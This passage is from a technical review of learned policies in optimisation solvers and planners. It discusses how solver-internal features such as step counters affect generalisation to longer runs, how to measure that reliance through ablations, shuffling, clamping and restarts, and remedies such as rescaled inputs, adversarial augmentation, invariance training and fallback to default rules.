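The strength of these conclusions depends on the number of test episodes. If each score comes from 100 independent episodes, the 95% interval for the change of −19 points runs from about −35 to −3, and the interval for the advantage of −13 points runs from about −26 to just above zero. We could then conclude that the features had become less useful, but not quite that they do harm. With 300 episodes per score, the second interval would be about −21 to −5, which excludes zero.

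These intervals don't account for differences between training runs, which more test episodes can't reduce. It is better to calculate the change separately for each training seed and examine how much it varies. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) gives an idea of the compute this requires. Its feature ablation used 17 learned optimisers per variant, each tested with 64 seeds. There were 119 optimisers in total, and each took about an hour to train on one GPU.

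The rule for choosing which trained policy to keep must also be the same for both versions, because it can have a large effect on the results. In *Exploration Policies for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis*, Delgado, Sánchez Sorondo and colleagues (2022) trained policies to guide a search for safe control strategies and saved many checkpoints during training. Checkpoints chosen for doing best on larger problems solved 695 problems on average, compared with 583 for those chosen by training reward.

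If training many policies takes too much compute, a single network can replace them. *ReCCoVER* (2022) does this in RL by adapting de Haan and colleagues' method of randomly hiding inputs. This is only an approximation, because the policies share one network and may perform worse than separately trained ones.

### How close published studies come

No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to a solver policy. Researchers usually remove features under training conditions and test larger problems separately. In *Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026), for example, removing the record of earlier decisions from a branching policy increased solving time and node counts in every problem family. But this ablation used standard-size problems, while the tests on larger problems compared complete methods. In their robot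 navigation study, Magnino and colleagues also removed the planner's statistics only under training conditions.

Two studies of optimisers tested progress inputs. *Auto-configuring Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff in Evolutionary Computation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a policy with nine inputs that adjusts an optimiser's settings as it runs. The researchers removed three groups of inputs in turn and retrained the policy on ten-dimensional problems. Removing any group made a significant difference, and the four inputs on search progress mattered most. *PABBO* (2025) describes a learned optimiser that searches for the best option by asking which of two options is preferable. It did better when it received t/T, the share of its query budget already used, although this result comes from a single one-dimensional test function. Both studies support using progress inputs,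 but neither result shows how their advantage changes when runs are longer than in training.

The branching study by Zarpellon and colleagues comes closest to the full comparison, and the advantage of its tree features grew on new problems. However, the two networks differed in size. The five seeds changed the solver's random choices during testing, so they don't measure variation between training runs. The study also didn't vary length and difficulty separately.

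*Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* includes the right kind of experiment, although it tests a random component of an optimiser rather than a feature. Optimisers with and without this component were trained on a task with sizes from 4 to 26, then tested on these and other sizes. Only a version with the random component worked across many sizes, though it did slightly worse than the others on small ones. Testing only within the training range would have favoured the wrong design.

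Outside work on solvers, Song and colleagues compared matched agents in their experiment with a hidden timer, but on new game levels instead of longer ones. The shortage of such comparisons may reflect a wider lack of attention to inputs. *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Neighborhood Selection in Local Search* (2026) argues that studies of RL in combinatorial search do not examine state representations and rewards enough.

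### A lesson in statistics from "When to Refine"

In *When to Refine*, Huang (2026) tested a learned gate that decides how long a robot's planner should search in Push-T, a block-pushing task. At each iteration, the planner evaluates 300 candidate plans and uses the best 30 to generate the next set. After five iterations, the gate either accepts the current plan or triggers ten more iterations. Its inputs are three solver-internal features: how much the first part of the plan has just changed, how much the predicted cost has fallen, and how much the best plans differ in their first part.

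The gate succeeded less often than a planner that always ran 15 iterations, but it also did less work. For a fair comparison, Huang calculated the expected result of choosing at random between 5 and 15 iterations, with the probabilities set to match the gate's workload. The gate evaluated 144,000 plans in total, compared with 84,000 for the 5-iteration planner and 189,000 for the 15-iteration planner. The random mixture therefore uses 15 iterations with probability

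(144,000 − 84,000) / (189,000 − 84,000) = 4/7,

and its expected success rate is 3/7 × 53.1% + 4/7 × 87.5% = 72.8%. The gate's success rate was 78.1%, or 5.4 points higher.

This mixture is close to a matched policy without the features, because a gate with no inputs can only make the same choice every time or choose at random. The result depended on the planning seed, which sets the random numbers used in the search.

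| Planning seed | Trials | Always 5 iterations | Always 15 iterations | Gate | Gate minus mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16 | 8 | 15 | 14 | +11.49 points |
| 99 | 16 | 9 | 13 | 11 | −1.14 points |
| Both | 32 | 17 | 28 | 25 | +5.36 points |

Seed 42 alone would have shown a large benefit, and seed 99 alone a small loss. The combined gain is fewer than two extra successes in 32 trials. When Huang matched the two methods by computing time instead of workload, the gain was 5.38 points, with a 95% interval from −6.68 to +16.55. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or moderate harm.

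The 32 trials came from only 16 scenes, each run with both seeds. Two trials from the same scene are not independent, so Huang calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling whole scenes. The interval still doesn't account for how much the result would vary if the gate were trained again.

Stopping the planner early also changes the random numbers that later searches receive, because the planner uses fewer of them. Huang tested two versions of a gate that acted only at the start of an episode. One version generated and discarded the random numbers it would have used in the skipped iterations. This difference is unrelated to the gate's quality, but it changed the outcome of at least three of the 32 trials. Tying each random number to a particular trial, planning decision and iteration would prevent such shifts and make the comparison less noisy.

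### Changing the inputs of a finished policy

An experimenter can also alter a feature given to a trained policy and leave everything else unchanged. The experimenter can then count how many decisions change on recorded solver states, which is quick but shows only that the policy uses the feature, or run the solver with the altered feature and compare the final results.

**Shuffling** replaces each value of a feature with a value from another decision. *Network Contention State Aware Dynamic Optimizer for Accelerator Collective Communication Libraries* (2026) reports such a test on a policy that configures how AI chips exchange data. One of the policy's inputs is a list of 128 numbers that summarises recent network conditions rather than a solver's state, but the method is the same. Shuffling this input changed 41.2% of the policy's decisions, so the policy uses it. The percentage doesn't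 show whether the changed decisions were worse.

The paper also attributes about 97% of the policy's total sensitivity to this list, but that is largely because the list contains so many numbers. A typical number in the list had slightly less influence than the network's layout (0.522 compared with 0.596).

Shuffling can create situations that could never occur. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the example of personal data in which shuffling produces retired children. In a solver's data, shuffling could similarly pair step 3 with a search tree of 5,000 nodes. The policy never learned what to do in that situation, so its decision may change for no meaningful reason.

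*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) uses two closely correlated features to show why shuffling makes such features look more important than they are. The real data lie near a diagonal line, but the shuffled data fill the whole square around it, so the importance score largely measures how the model behaves far from its training data. *TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test for such inflated scores.

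One remedy is to shuffle values only between similar situations, such as decisions at about the same stage of a search. This can lead to the opposite mistake of underestimating the policy's reliance on a feature, because a feature that the others almost determine will barely change. Shuffling the whole group of features together avoids this. The 2019 paper instead recommends training another model, as in the matched comparison.

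**Freezing** holds a feature at one value for the rest of the run. Muppidi and colleagues tested an extreme version by setting one input at a time to zero. A step count of zero means the game has just begun, so a lower score may come from giving the policy false information later in the game.

**Clamping** requires no retraining and changes a value only when it leaves the training range. If no training run went past step 1,000, the policy would receive 1,000 at every later step. An improvement on long episodes would be good evidence that unfamiliar step counts were hurting the policy. A lack of improvement would be less conclusive, because a policy that learned to wind down near step 1,000 would keep doing so for the rest of the run. Clamping seems well suited to solver policies, but published tests of it are hard to find.

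**Resetting a counter** can show whether a policy relies on elapsed time. The clearest published case is the learned optimiser VeLO, which did badly when run past its planned end and usually did better when Metz and colleagues corrected the planned length. A reset can also mislead, however. When they cleared VeLO's whole state partway through training, the loss often jumped and only partly recovered. The same jump occurred when VeLO was applied to a model partly trained by another optimiser. VeLO had always started with untrained models, so in both cases it received the inputs for a new run with a partly trained model. The jump therefore doesn't show that the progress inputs were harmful. VeLO's test with an update only every tenth step is also hard to interpret, because it changed two things at once.

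Even a reset that creates no impossible state can't distinguish good reliance from bad. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a task where the best policy is to stay in place until the final step and then jump. A policy without a clock can't do this, and resetting a perfect policy's clock would ruin it. In Suau and colleagues' example, an agent always follows the same route, so the step number stands in for its location. A reset would disrupt both policies, but only the second could have learned to rely on something more reliable.

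**Swapping in values from another run** replaces all the solver-internal features together, so they remain consistent with one another. For example, the experimenter could run the solver on a hard problem while giving the policy the solver statistics from an easy one. If the policy's decisions match those from the easy run, it relies on the statistics much more than on the instance features. But the statistics may be impossible for the hard problem, which would make the result hard to interpret.

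### From changed decisions to worse results

Restarting a solver from a saved state can show whether a feature led the policy to a worse decision. It works as follows:

1. Save the solver's complete state at a decision late in a long run, including its random number generator.
2. Record the policy's choice with the real inputs and with altered ones, such as a clamped step count.
3. If the choices differ, continue from the saved state with each of them, using the same rule for all later decisions.
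4. Compare the results over many such decisions.

If the choices made with clamped inputs usually turn out better, the unfamiliar values were misleading the policy. This test is technically feasible, since *SAT-ACT* already runs a SAT solver from the same saved state with different branching choices, though to produce training data. Huang proposes a similar test for the gate, in which one copy of the robot's simulation carries out the current plan while the other searches for longer. The method evaluates one decision at a time, however, so it can miss harm that builds up over many decisions.

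### Checking whether the inputs are familiar

A range check requires no new training and no changes to the policy. For each feature, the experimenter records the lowest and highest values in training and calculates the share of test decisions where the feature falls outside that range. Plotting this share against the step number is useful because the inputs may stay within the training range for most of a run and leave it only near the end.

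Zarpellon and colleagues published such a check for the number of variables the solver could branch on. The number was mostly below 50 in training but sometimes exceeded 300 on test problems. Their policy with tree features still did better than the one without them, so unfamiliar inputs are a warning sign but do not prove that the features hurt performance.

Checking one feature at a time can also miss unfamiliar combinations. Delgado and colleagues used only yes-or-no features, which can't go out of range, because a network might not handle unseen numbers well. But the policy had 17 such features besides those for event labels. These 17 allow up to 131,072 combinations, and one of the training problems had only 91 transitions to explore. An experimenter can look for unfamiliar combinations by measuring the distance from each test input to the nearest training input and comparing it with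 the same distance for new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

None of these checks can detect when a feature value seen in training calls for a different action in a test run. A range check, for example, would have found nothing wrong with the earlier 15-step stopping rule, because its input never left the training range. To detect such a change, the experimenter needs to know the right action in a sample of test situations, either from an expert rule such as strong branching or from restarts of a saved state. The experimenter can then check whether the right action differs between training and test situations with the same feature values.

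## How can harmful reliance be prevented?

A designer can remove a risky input, express it in a form that varies less between problems, train the policy on a wider range of episodes, or return control to the solver's default rule when conditions become unfamiliar. The right choice depends on the cause of the failure, since a counter that goes outside its training range needs a different remedy from a confidence estimate whose meaning changes on harder problems. The evidence for most of these remedies is indirect, because the studies either concern agents that aren't solvers or don't include a matched policy with the original inputs for comparison.

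### Removing inputs

Removing inputs can prevent harmful reliance, because a policy can't rely on an input it never receives and training has fewer false correlations to pick up. Some evidence comes from a debate about programmatic policies, which are short programs with conditions and loops instead of neural networks. Several earlier studies found that these programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, re-examined three of the benchmarks and changed how the networks were designed and trained.

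One benchmark is Karel, where an agent moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Training used 8×8 or 12×12 grids, and the test used a 100×100 grid. The table gives average returns on the small grids and then on the large one. A perfect score is 1.

| Policy | What it observes | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Nearby cells | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.00 |
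| Convolutional network | Whole grid | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 |
| Recurrent network | Nearby cells | 0.13 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.02 |
| Simple network | Nearby cells and its last action | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The simple network did at least as well as the program on every task, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs, because the simple and convolutional networks differ in design as well as in what they observe. The recurrent network also observed only nearby cells and mostly failed, so a smaller view was not enough.

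The successful network also received its own last action as an extra input. Without it, an agent halfway up a staircase can't tell whether it was climbing or descending. The same kind of input caused the copycat problem in imitation learning. RL may be less prone to that problem, because an agent that only repeats its last action earns a low return during training.

In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the reward instead. They kept the same 29 sensors but halved the reward for speed along the track. With the original reward, all three networks in an earlier study had crashed on every test track. With the new one, 13 of 30 networks learned to complete the easier training track. Of those 13, 10 also completed the first of its two test tracks and 9 completed the second. All four networks that learned the harder training track completed both of its test tracks. But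 the average lap on the easier training track slowed from 54 to 77 seconds. The solver equivalent would be a stopping rule that waits longer before giving up, which wastes some time on easy problems.

A later re-examination of the same three benchmarks, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* (2026), concludes that neural policies can match or exceed programs when trained with changes such as sparse observations and cautious rewards. Because this conclusion is about the combined changes, it doesn't settle how much the inputs contribute. The paper also states that generalisation requires a design that can represent a policy that generalises and a training method that can find that policy.

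Removing inputs can make a good policy easier to find, but it can also remove information that a good policy needs. Without its tree features, Zarpellon and colleagues' branching policy needed 37% more nodes on new problems. Removal is therefore safest for inputs that a matched comparison has shown to be unhelpful. If an input is too useful to remove, RL training with unscaled advantages may reduce the risk that the policy learns a shortcut.

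### Ratios, logarithms and counters that reset

Many solver statistics can be written in several forms. The table compares five ways to describe progress in an invented solver that restarts every 50 steps. Training runs last 1,000 steps and the test run lasts 10,000.

| Form of the input | Values in training | Values in the long run | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 | None |
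| Logarithm of the step count (base 10) | 0 to 3 | 0 to 4 | Small differences between late steps |
| Share of the step limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | Number of steps completed |
| Change in step count | 1 | 1 | All information about progress |
| Steps since the last restart | 0 to 49 | 0 to 49 | Total length of the run |

Only the first two forms leave their training range, and the logarithm does so by much less. But the forms that stay in range have usually discarded information that the policy may need. For example, Fast Downward's open-list changes shrink towards zero in long runs, so they give the policy little information.

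*Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Interior Point Methods in Convex Quadratic Programming* (Bertoncini, De Marchi and colleagues, 2025) combines ratios with logarithms. Its solver uses an interior-point method to minimise a quadratic function under linear constraints. The method approaches the solution from inside the region that the inequality constraints allow, and a barrier term keeps it away from the edges. The solver gradually shrinks the barrier parameter ν, an error tolerance and three weights that stabilise the calculation, and the policy chooses how fast to shrink them.

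It receives four numbers: the barrier parameter, the tolerance and two residuals, or remaining errors. For a problem whose only constraints are equations Ax = b, the first residual and the corresponding input are

r = ‖Ax − b‖ / max(‖A‖, ‖b‖)

input = −log(r + 10⁻⁹),

where ‖·‖ measures the size of a vector or matrix. Suppose the constraints are in kilograms, the violation ‖Ax − b‖ is 0.02 and the divisor is 4. Then r is 0.005 and the input is 2.3 (with base-10 logarithms). In grams, the violation is 20 and the divisor is 4,000, so the input is again 2.3. Without the division, the input would have changed from 1.7 to −1.3 although the problem is the same.

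Bertoncini and colleagues trained the policy on random problems with 5 to 50 variables, which took less than eight hours on a laptop. They then tested it on 100 problems from Maros–Mészáros, a standard collection of difficult quadratic programs. The learned policy was faster than the solver's fixed settings on about 74% of them, and it solved half of the problems within 40 milliseconds, about 2.3 times as fast as the fixed settings. However, it solved only about 92% of the problems, while the fixed settings solved all of them. The study did not include a version with unscaled residuals, so it is unknown how much the scaling contributed.

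Rescaling also left the policy with an input that rises with the step count. This input is −log ν, where the barrier parameter ν starts at 1 and shrinks at every decision. If the policy multiplies ν by 0.3 each time, which is typical of its choices, the input rises by 0.52 per decision. It reaches 13 after 25 decisions, the limit in training, and about 16 after 31, when ν hits its minimum. The benchmark tests allowed 50 decisions, so some of the higher values may have been rare in training, although the paper doesn't examine whether this explains any of the failures.

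Another way to keep a policy's inputs in range is to use counters that reset. *Solve Smart, Not Often* (Ai, Barbalho and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that decides when to re-solve an integer program as its costs change, for example when traffic changes the best delivery routes. Each new solve has a fixed cost, but keeping an old solution may become expensive. One of the policy's inputs is the age of the current solution, which resets to 0 when the program is solved again and otherwise rises by 1 per step.

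In the set-covering test, the policy re-solved the program 22 times in 1,000 steps, or about once every 45 steps. If it kept that rate over 10,000 steps, the age would take similar values, but a clock would be outside its training range for 90% of the run.

This protection depends on the resets continuing. Ai and colleagues argue that the best policy solves the program less and less often while conditions are stable, because additional data improves the solution by ever smaller amounts. A longer stable period than any in training could therefore produce ages outside the training range. The age would also leave that range if the policy wrongly stopped re-solving the program.

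The paper didn't compare the age with a clock. Its only feature ablation removed two counts of the available data, one of which restarts whenever a detector reports a change in the costs. Removing them raised the total loss by 17%, from 2,280 to 2,676. This is direct evidence that such counts can help, but the runs were all 1,000 steps long.

### Training on more varied episodes

Adding longer runs to the training data exposes the policy to high counter values, and using a better mix of problems can keep it from learning a false connection between a counter and the right action.

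The second effect has a drawback, as the earlier example of a solver with a quick and a thorough strategy shows. In the original training data, 82% of the runs that passed 1,000 steps were on hard problems, so the policy learned to switch to the thorough strategy at that point. If the designer replaces half of the easy problems with longer easy ones, 90% of which pass 1,000 steps, hard problems make up only 32% of the runs that get that far, and the policy learns not to switch. Not switching is right for 80% of such runs if all the easy problems are long, but wrong for 82% of them on the original mix. The more varied training makes the policy less dependent on the counter but doesn't help it identify hard problems, so it also needs a better input, such as progress per step.

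For learned optimisers, researchers have widened the range of run lengths by drawing them from a long-tailed distribution or, in ELO, by resuming earlier runs. In branch and bound, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Generalization for Exact Combinatorial Solvers via Adversarial Instance Augmentation*, instead varied the structure of the problems. Their method, AdaSolver, trains a second network to create problems that the branching policy finds difficult. The imitation version works as follows:

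1. The second network receives a training problem as a graph and chooses a small share of its variables, constraints or connections to remove, typically 1%.
2. A filter rejects altered problems that differ too much from the originals.
3. Strong branching solves the remaining ones, and its decisions become new training examples.
4. The branching policy trains on the original and new examples. The second network earns a reward if the policy makes larger errors on the altered problems, with penalties for large changes and for problems that have no solution.

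Liu and colleagues applied this to the graph network of Gasse and colleagues. The largest test problems had 6 to 16 times as many constraints as the training problems. Most runs on these largest problems reached the 15-minute limit, so the table gives their primal-dual integral, for which lower is also better. Each pair shows the ordinary graph network first and AdaSolver second.

| Problem class | Training size, seconds | Second size, seconds | Largest size, integral | SCIP's default rule, largest size |
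|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 9.3 / 6.3 | 96 / 74 | 23,787 / 21,793 | 23,564 |
| Combinatorial auction | 2.2 / 1.6 | 20 / 16 | 2,293 / 2,107 | 2,658 |
| Facility location | 52 / 35 | 235 / 147 | 32,303 / 28,231 | 27,527 |
| Independent set | 11 / 7.4 | 254 / 210 | 5,169 / 5,152 | 5,683 |

AdaSolver reduced solving times by 26% to 33% on problems of the training size, so much of its benefit is a general improvement rather than protection against poor performance on larger problems. It still did slightly worse than SCIP's default rule on the largest facility-location problems.

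Varying the training problems isn't enough on its own. Liu and colleagues also tried removing parts of the training problems at random. On set-covering problems of the training size, this worked as well as AdaSolver (6.1 seconds compared with 6.3). On problems with eight times as many constraints, random removal did worse than no augmentation, with an integral of 15,551 compared with 11,899 for the ordinary network and 10,691 for AdaSolver. Testing only at the training size would not have revealed this.

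AdaSolver doubles the training time, mainly because strong branching has to solve the altered problems. It only removes parts of existing problems, so it doesn't create larger ones. All the policies in this comparison used the same kinds of inputs, so the results don't show whether augmentation reduces reliance on the search statistics among those inputs.

### Training for invariance

A policy is invariant to a change if the change does not affect its decision. The right kind of invariance can make what a policy learned in short episodes apply to longer ones.

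Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn to reach nearby goals and then have to reach distant ones. They call a policy planning-invariant if it takes the same action a in state s whether it is heading for the final goal g or for a suitable waypoint w on the way:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

They derive such a policy from a distance d that satisfies the triangle inequality,

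d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

Suppose the policy acts optimally whenever the goal is closer than some distance c. For a goal up to twice as far away, it can act as if it were heading for a waypoint within that distance, and then continue to the goal. The same argument extends the result to 4c, 8c and so on.

Real policies succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. After three doublings, a policy that keeps 80% of its success rate each time has 51% of it left, and one that keeps 50% has 12.5% left. Myers and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals up to 10 metres away in a maze, then tested it at longer distances. No method generalised perfectly. When the distance rose from 15 to 30 metres, a method based on the triangle inequality kept 93% of its success rate, while a standard method kept 10%. From 25 to 50 metres, the first method kept 25% and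 the standard method kept none.

The theorem assumes that the short training episodes cover every state that a long episode can reach. A step counter among the inputs breaks this assumption, because a state that includes step 1,001 can't occur in a run of 1,000 steps. Removing the counter may not be enough to satisfy the assumption in a solver, because a SAT solver accumulates clauses and a search tree grows. The theorem is more relevant to solvers whose late states resemble earlier ones.

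In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023) use a different invariance. They train networks to carry out classic algorithms, such as sorting, and then test them on larger inputs. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that different inputs can share the same next step. Bubble sort, for example, starts by comparing the first two numbers in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. It therefore takes the same first step on [2, 1, 3] and [2, 1, 5, 3], but not on [2, 5, 1, 3].

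For each training example, the researchers made a larger copy by adding elements that didn't change the next step. They trained the network to represent that step the same way for both inputs, and differently from the other possible steps. The larger copies had at most one more element than the largest original examples, so the network never trained on inputs of the test size.

The method also uses hints, which are records of the algorithm's intermediate states. This table gives accuracy scores on larger inputs for 5 of the 17 algorithms.

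| Algorithm | Ordinary training with hints | Training without hints | Hint-ReLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | 32.1% | 68.5% | 95.2% |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5% | 57.6% | 76.8% |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths) | 46.5% | 40.8% | 72.2% |
| Binary search | 74.6% | 93.2% | 89.7% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Hint-ReLIC did better than training without hints on 15 of the 17 algorithms. Part of its advantage over ordinary training came from extra hints that reverse the direction of pointers. These hints alone raised the heapsort score to 49.1%.

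A designer could train a branching policy the same way, by copying a recorded decision, changing only the step count and penalising the policy if its choice changes. Strong branching normally makes the same choice for the same subproblem at step 10 and at step 5,000. But if the step count never affects the right choice, removing it from the policy's inputs is simpler. Invariance training is more useful when different parts of the input are irrelevant at different decisions, like the numbers that bubble sort isn't currently comparing. Its main drawback is that someone has to work out which changes are harmless for each algorithm.

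The table also shows that ordinary training with hints often did worse than training without them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained networks without hints, using only inputs and final answers. The networks reached 98.7% on sorting, compared with 95.2% for the previous best method. The training also required similar internal representations for lists with the same relative order, such as [2, 1, 3] and [20, 5, 90], because any comparison-based sorting method treats these alike. Training without hints may have worked well because hints force a network to copy an algorithm's sequential steps, while a network without them can work on many elements in parallel.

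These results don't directly support hiding a solver's internal state from a policy, because hints have a different role. Hints are targets that the network learns to predict during training, and the true hints aren't available at test time. A solver-internal feature is an input that the policy receives at every decision, including at test time. The closest equivalent in these networks is a loop that feeds their predicted intermediate states back in as inputs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova kept this loop when they removed the hints, and the loop noticeably improved the results.

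### Falling back on the default rule

A solver with a learned policy usually still contains the hand-written rule that the policy replaced. A simple safeguard is to apply the range check from the previous section at every decision and use the hand-written rule whenever an input falls outside its training range. This prevents the policy from acting on, for example, a step count ten times higher than any in its training data.

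Like any such check, this safeguard doesn't detect when familiar values have a new meaning or appear in unfamiliar combinations. It may also act too late. If a branching policy makes poor choices near the top of a search tree, the default rule must continue from a much larger tree. If a policy wrongly stops the solver, there is no run left for the default rule to take over.

False alarms are another drawback. Zarpellon and colleagues' policy has 86 inputs. If each stayed in range for 99.9% of ordinary decisions, and the inputs were independent, at least one would be out of range in about 8% of those decisions. Even when an input really is unfamiliar, the default rule isn't always better than the learned policy.

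A milder safeguard is to limit what the policy can do. Bertoncini and colleagues' policy can shrink each parameter only by a factor between 0.05 and 0.95 per decision. This limit is part of a design that preserves the solver's guarantee of eventually reaching a solution. The policy still left about 8% of the benchmark problems unsolved, because the solver isn't guaranteed to finish within the iteration limit.

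A fallback based on time would cover such cases without checking any features. Within one second, the learned policy solved 66 of the benchmark problems and the fixed settings solved 65. Only the policy solved 8 of these and only the fixed settings solved 7, for a total of 73 different problems. A solver that tried the policy for one second and then restarted with the fixed settings would solve all 73 within two seconds. More generally, alternating between two methods in equal shares takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one alone. This protects against failures of any cause, but only if the solver can run both methods separately and recognise a finished solution. It doesn't help a robot that has already acted on a bad plan.

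### What sample-based guarantees cover

Theoretical results can also bound how much worse a policy does on new problems than on its training problems. *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Score-Based Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (Cheng and Basu, 2025) proves such bounds for policies that score the available choices when branching, choosing the next subproblem or adding constraints. The scoring functions must be piecewise polynomial, as linear rules and many common neural networks are.

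These are sample-complexity bounds. They give a number of training problems that is enough to bring the average training result close to the expected result on new problems from the same distribution. Training on that many problems protects against a policy that fits the quirks of a small training set, but not against one that relies on a step counter that is useful throughout the training distribution and misleading outside it, because the counter would still be useful on any problems added from that distribution.

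Extending the guarantee to a different distribution requires an extra term. Let p now be the distribution of training problems, q the distribution of test problems and M the highest possible cost of a run. A standard inequality gives

expected cost under q ≤ expected cost under p + M × TV(p, q),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same set of problems. With a one-hour time limit and a distance of 0.3, the average solving time could rise by up to 18 minutes. If every test problem is larger than every training problem, the distance is 1 and the inequality allows every run to take the full hour.

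Liu and colleagues derive bounds for AdaSolver that include a term for the distance between the training and test distributions. In the imitation version, another term is √(log(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of training samples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For δ = 0.05, this term falls from 0.012 with 10,000 samples to 0.0012 with a million, while the distance term stays the same. The bound limits only the policy's error in copying strong branching in situations that strong branching reaches, so it doesn't limit the size of the policy's own search tree.

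The bound for RL applies to the policy's own runs, but it multiplies the distance by a sum over all decisions. If each decision can increase the difference between two problems by 5%, and later rewards count in full, this sum is about 2,600 for 100 decisions and 346,000 for 200.
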